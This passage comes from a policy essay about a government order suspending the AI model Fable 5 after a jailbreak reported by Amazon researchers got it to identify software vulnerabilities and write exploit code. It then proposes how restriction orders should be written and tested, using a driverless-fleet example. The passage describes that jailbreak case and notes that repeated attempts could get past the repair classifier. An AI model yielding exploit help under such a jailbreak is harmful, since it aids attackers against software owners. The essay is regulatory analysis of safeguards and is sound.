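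The government did not publish the order, and Perez notes that it did not state the legal basis either. Most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way round the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government was therefore concerned that anyone who learned of the jailbreak could get hacking help that the safeguards should have blocked.

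Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, argued that the weakness was narrow. It said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models.

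Later tests supported much of this reply. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

The tests are weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could unlock, because they covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which turned out to be easy. An independent tester could have settled this by collecting 60 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models can't, and trying them on Fable 5 with the jailbreak. If Fable 5 completed none, the jailbreak would probably unlock less than 5% of such tasks. If it completed 30, the government would have had a strong case. The government may have had such evidence, but it hasn't published any.

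Anthropic says that perfect safeguards are probably impossible for any AI model, and neither the order nor the reply depended on whether it could build them. Some weakness will therefore remain, and it is a fundamental safety problem only if the remaining harm is above the tolerable level. The two sides had no agreed way to measure that harm.

Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

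- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would have helped both sides state their disagreement. But Anthropic's proposal doesn't give a score at which a government should restrict a model, and the companies drafting it have an interest in setting that score high.

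The order's scope also fitted the danger poorly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. Such controls can keep a technology away from foreign rivals, but an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The order was written as a restriction, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

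On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

That figure would be less reassuring if attackers could keep trying. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice so many attempts. The 99% applies only to the known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

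The repair also makes the classifier block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the improvement may come from narrowing what the system can be used for.

It is hard to tell why the government lifted the order. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may not have been the main reason. Other developers therefore can't tell which weakness would lead to a similar order or what fix would end it.

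### A model order

A better order would state the conditions for lifting it at the start. In the example below, a driverless fleet enters a closed freeway lane once for every 500 closures it approaches. The regulator would tolerate one in 1,000, and the developer says its repair will achieve one in 5,000.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | A car enters a freeway lane that cones, barriers or signs have closed. An entry that a person in the car prevents also counts |
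| Operating domain | The fleet makes no driverless freeway trips. City trips continue, as do freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel |
| Software version | Test results count only for the version tested, unless the developer shows that an update cannot affect how the cars handle closures |
| First test | 60 closure layouts, in a simulator or on a track, that the developer has not seen. At most three failures |
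| Second test | 4,750 different freeway closures with a specialist at the wheel. At most one failure |
| Who checks | A tester whom the regulator chooses and the developer pays. The regulator also compares 150 randomly chosen reports with the original recordings |
| Staged return | A tenth of the fleet returns to freeways for 5,000 closures, then the rest |
| Recurrence | After any entry, the developer immediately closes that stretch to the whole fleet and reports within 24 hours. A third entry during the staged return sends all the cars back to the second test |
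| Decision | The regulator answers within 14 days of receiving the results and publishes its reasons |
| Review date | 20 weeks after the order begins |

Before signing an order, the regulator should check that the developer can carry it out. A taxi company can easily keep its cars off freeways, but Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them, though the exact share is uncertain because two language models classified the incidents. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the obstacle in cases involving physical harm or AI agents was usually the lack of a technical means to stop the system. A regulator can test in an afternoon whether a developer has that means.

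#### Choosing the exposure and results

The first test quickly rejects bad repairs. Suppose again that the old software fails on 30% of such layouts. A repair that lowers this rate to 3% would pass the test 89% of the time, and one that only halves it would pass 1.5% of the time. Allowing three failures is fairer to the developer than demanding a perfect score, because even the better repair would get a perfect score only 16% of the time.

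The second test has to show that the rate on real freeways is below one in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 closures without an entry would be enough. But a fleet with a true rate of one in 5,000 would fail that test 45% of the time. If the test instead used 4,750 closures and allowed one entry, that fleet would fail only 25% of the time, and a fleet with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still pass only 5% of the time. If the supervised cars could visit 100 different closures a night, the longer test would take about seven weeks.

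The regulator has to choose one of these tests in advance. If it let the developer stop after 3,000 clean closures or continue to 4,750 after a single entry, a fleet with a rate of one entry in 1,000 closures would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 8%.

The tester should choose the closures and count each one once, even if 50 cars pass it, because they all run the same software.

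A good repair would still fail at least one of the two tests about a third of the time, so the order could allow a second attempt, with new layouts and closures, before the review date. With unlimited attempts, a bad repair would eventually pass by luck.

#### Deciding what a recurrence triggers

During the staged return, a recurrence could be bad luck or a sign that the repair doesn't work. The table shows how often different rules would send the cars back to supervised tests within 5,000 closures.

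| Entries that send the cars back | Repair works (1 in 5,000) | Barely tolerable (1 in 1,000) | Repair did nothing (1 in 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% | 99.7% |

Sending the cars back after a single entry would stop most fleets with a good repair, and would give the developer a strong reason not to report the entry. Waiting for a third entry would rarely stop a fleet with a good repair, but would let an unrepaired fleet enter one more closure than the two-entry rule would. If an entry is likely to kill someone, the regulator should choose the stricter rule and accept more false alarms. It should also keep the power to stop the cars after any single unusually dangerous entry, such as one in which a car drove at workers without braking.

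A fleet with a good repair has less than a 1% chance of triggering the three-entry rule in two separate returns. If the cars go back to supervised tests twice, the regulator should therefore treat a permanent freeway ban as the likely outcome and require the developer to explain why another repair would be different.

#### Setting a review date

A temporary restriction with no review date can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The 20 weeks come from the earlier example, in which a pause cost $200,000 a week and ending the service would cost $4 million. That period also leaves time for both tests if the repair is ready within about ten weeks.

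On the review date, the regulator should lift the restriction, extend it once for a stated reason, or make it permanent. If the developer has no working repair, the permanent ban can cover only freeways, because the problem never involved the city service. A failed test shouldn't count as proof that the problem is fundamental, and the regulator can reopen a permanent ban if the developer later brings new evidence.

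#### Adapting the order to a language model

An order on Fable 5 could use most of the same clauses. The failure mode would be a jailbreak that gives the public hacking abilities no other public model provides, and the restriction would cover requests about hacking instead of the whole model. The first test could be the 60 tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. For the second, independent experts could search for new jailbreaks for a fixed number of hours, since a random sample of ordinary requests would contain few serious attacks.

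Access could return first to organisations the developer has vetted and then to everyone, much as it did in June. A new jailbreak would count as a recurrence if it scored above an agreed level on Anthropic's four criteria.

The review date would have to come sooner than for a taxi fleet. If rival models gain the same abilities, the restriction stops protecting anyone, even if the developer has repaired nothing. The taxi order would still protect people, because a car in a closed lane is just as dangerous to a construction worker when a competitor's cars make the same mistake.

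### Fixed criteria or discretion

California's rules for driverless vehicles contain both fixed criteria and wide discretion. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the DMV can refuse or revoke a permit because of an "unreasonable risk" that the rules don't define. But an ordinary driverless car must complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before the company can apply to carry the public.

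The mileage requirement is easy to check but provides little evidence of safety. Even a fleet with five times the human rate of injury crashes would have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one, and a company could improve its chances by choosing easy roads. The requirement may still help expose frequent faults.

Fixed criteria can also leave gaps. Covington notes that seven kinds of change require a new application in California, such as raising the automation level or changing the days of operation. A new version of the driving software is not on the list, although an update caused Waymo's school-bus fault in 2025. If the DMV had written an order in May covering only construction zones, passing the tests in that order would have entitled Waymo to return even if its cars also tried to overtake police vehicles. Some discretion is necessary because nobody can list every failure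 mode in advance.

But discretion makes it difficult for a developer to decide whether a repair is worth paying for. It also lets regulators act on considerations other than safety. The Straits Times reports that China had already frozen robotaxi approvals for several months in late 2024, after taxi drivers' fears for their jobs led to protests in Wuhan. Calming the public may be a legitimate aim, but the developers could not have achieved it by improving their software. In California, a hearing within 21 days is of limited use to a company if there is no published standard it can show it has met.

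The regulator needs more discretion to impose a restriction than to keep one. When it first decides whether to restrict a system, it has little information and people may be in danger, so waiting for a fixed number of failures could lead to harm. By the time a developer has passed the agreed tests, the regulator has had months to look for other hazards. If it still wants to keep the restriction, it should have to name the new hazard, give its evidence, and set a test for that hazard with its own deadline.

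This arrangement could be too lenient if the regulator chose bad numbers. For example, the regulator might discover that closures with workers present are much harder for the cars than the empty ones in the test. It should be able to correct such a mistake, but only if it publishes the reason and applies the new standard to every company with similar cars.

For the most advanced language models, regulators often can't yet say what failure rate they would tolerate or how to measure it. They can still set the procedure by naming the suspected hazard, the independent tester and the date of the decision in the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under an order that met those terms, regulators could keep a dangerous jailbreak technique secret and still publish how much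 it helped an attacker, compared with other models.
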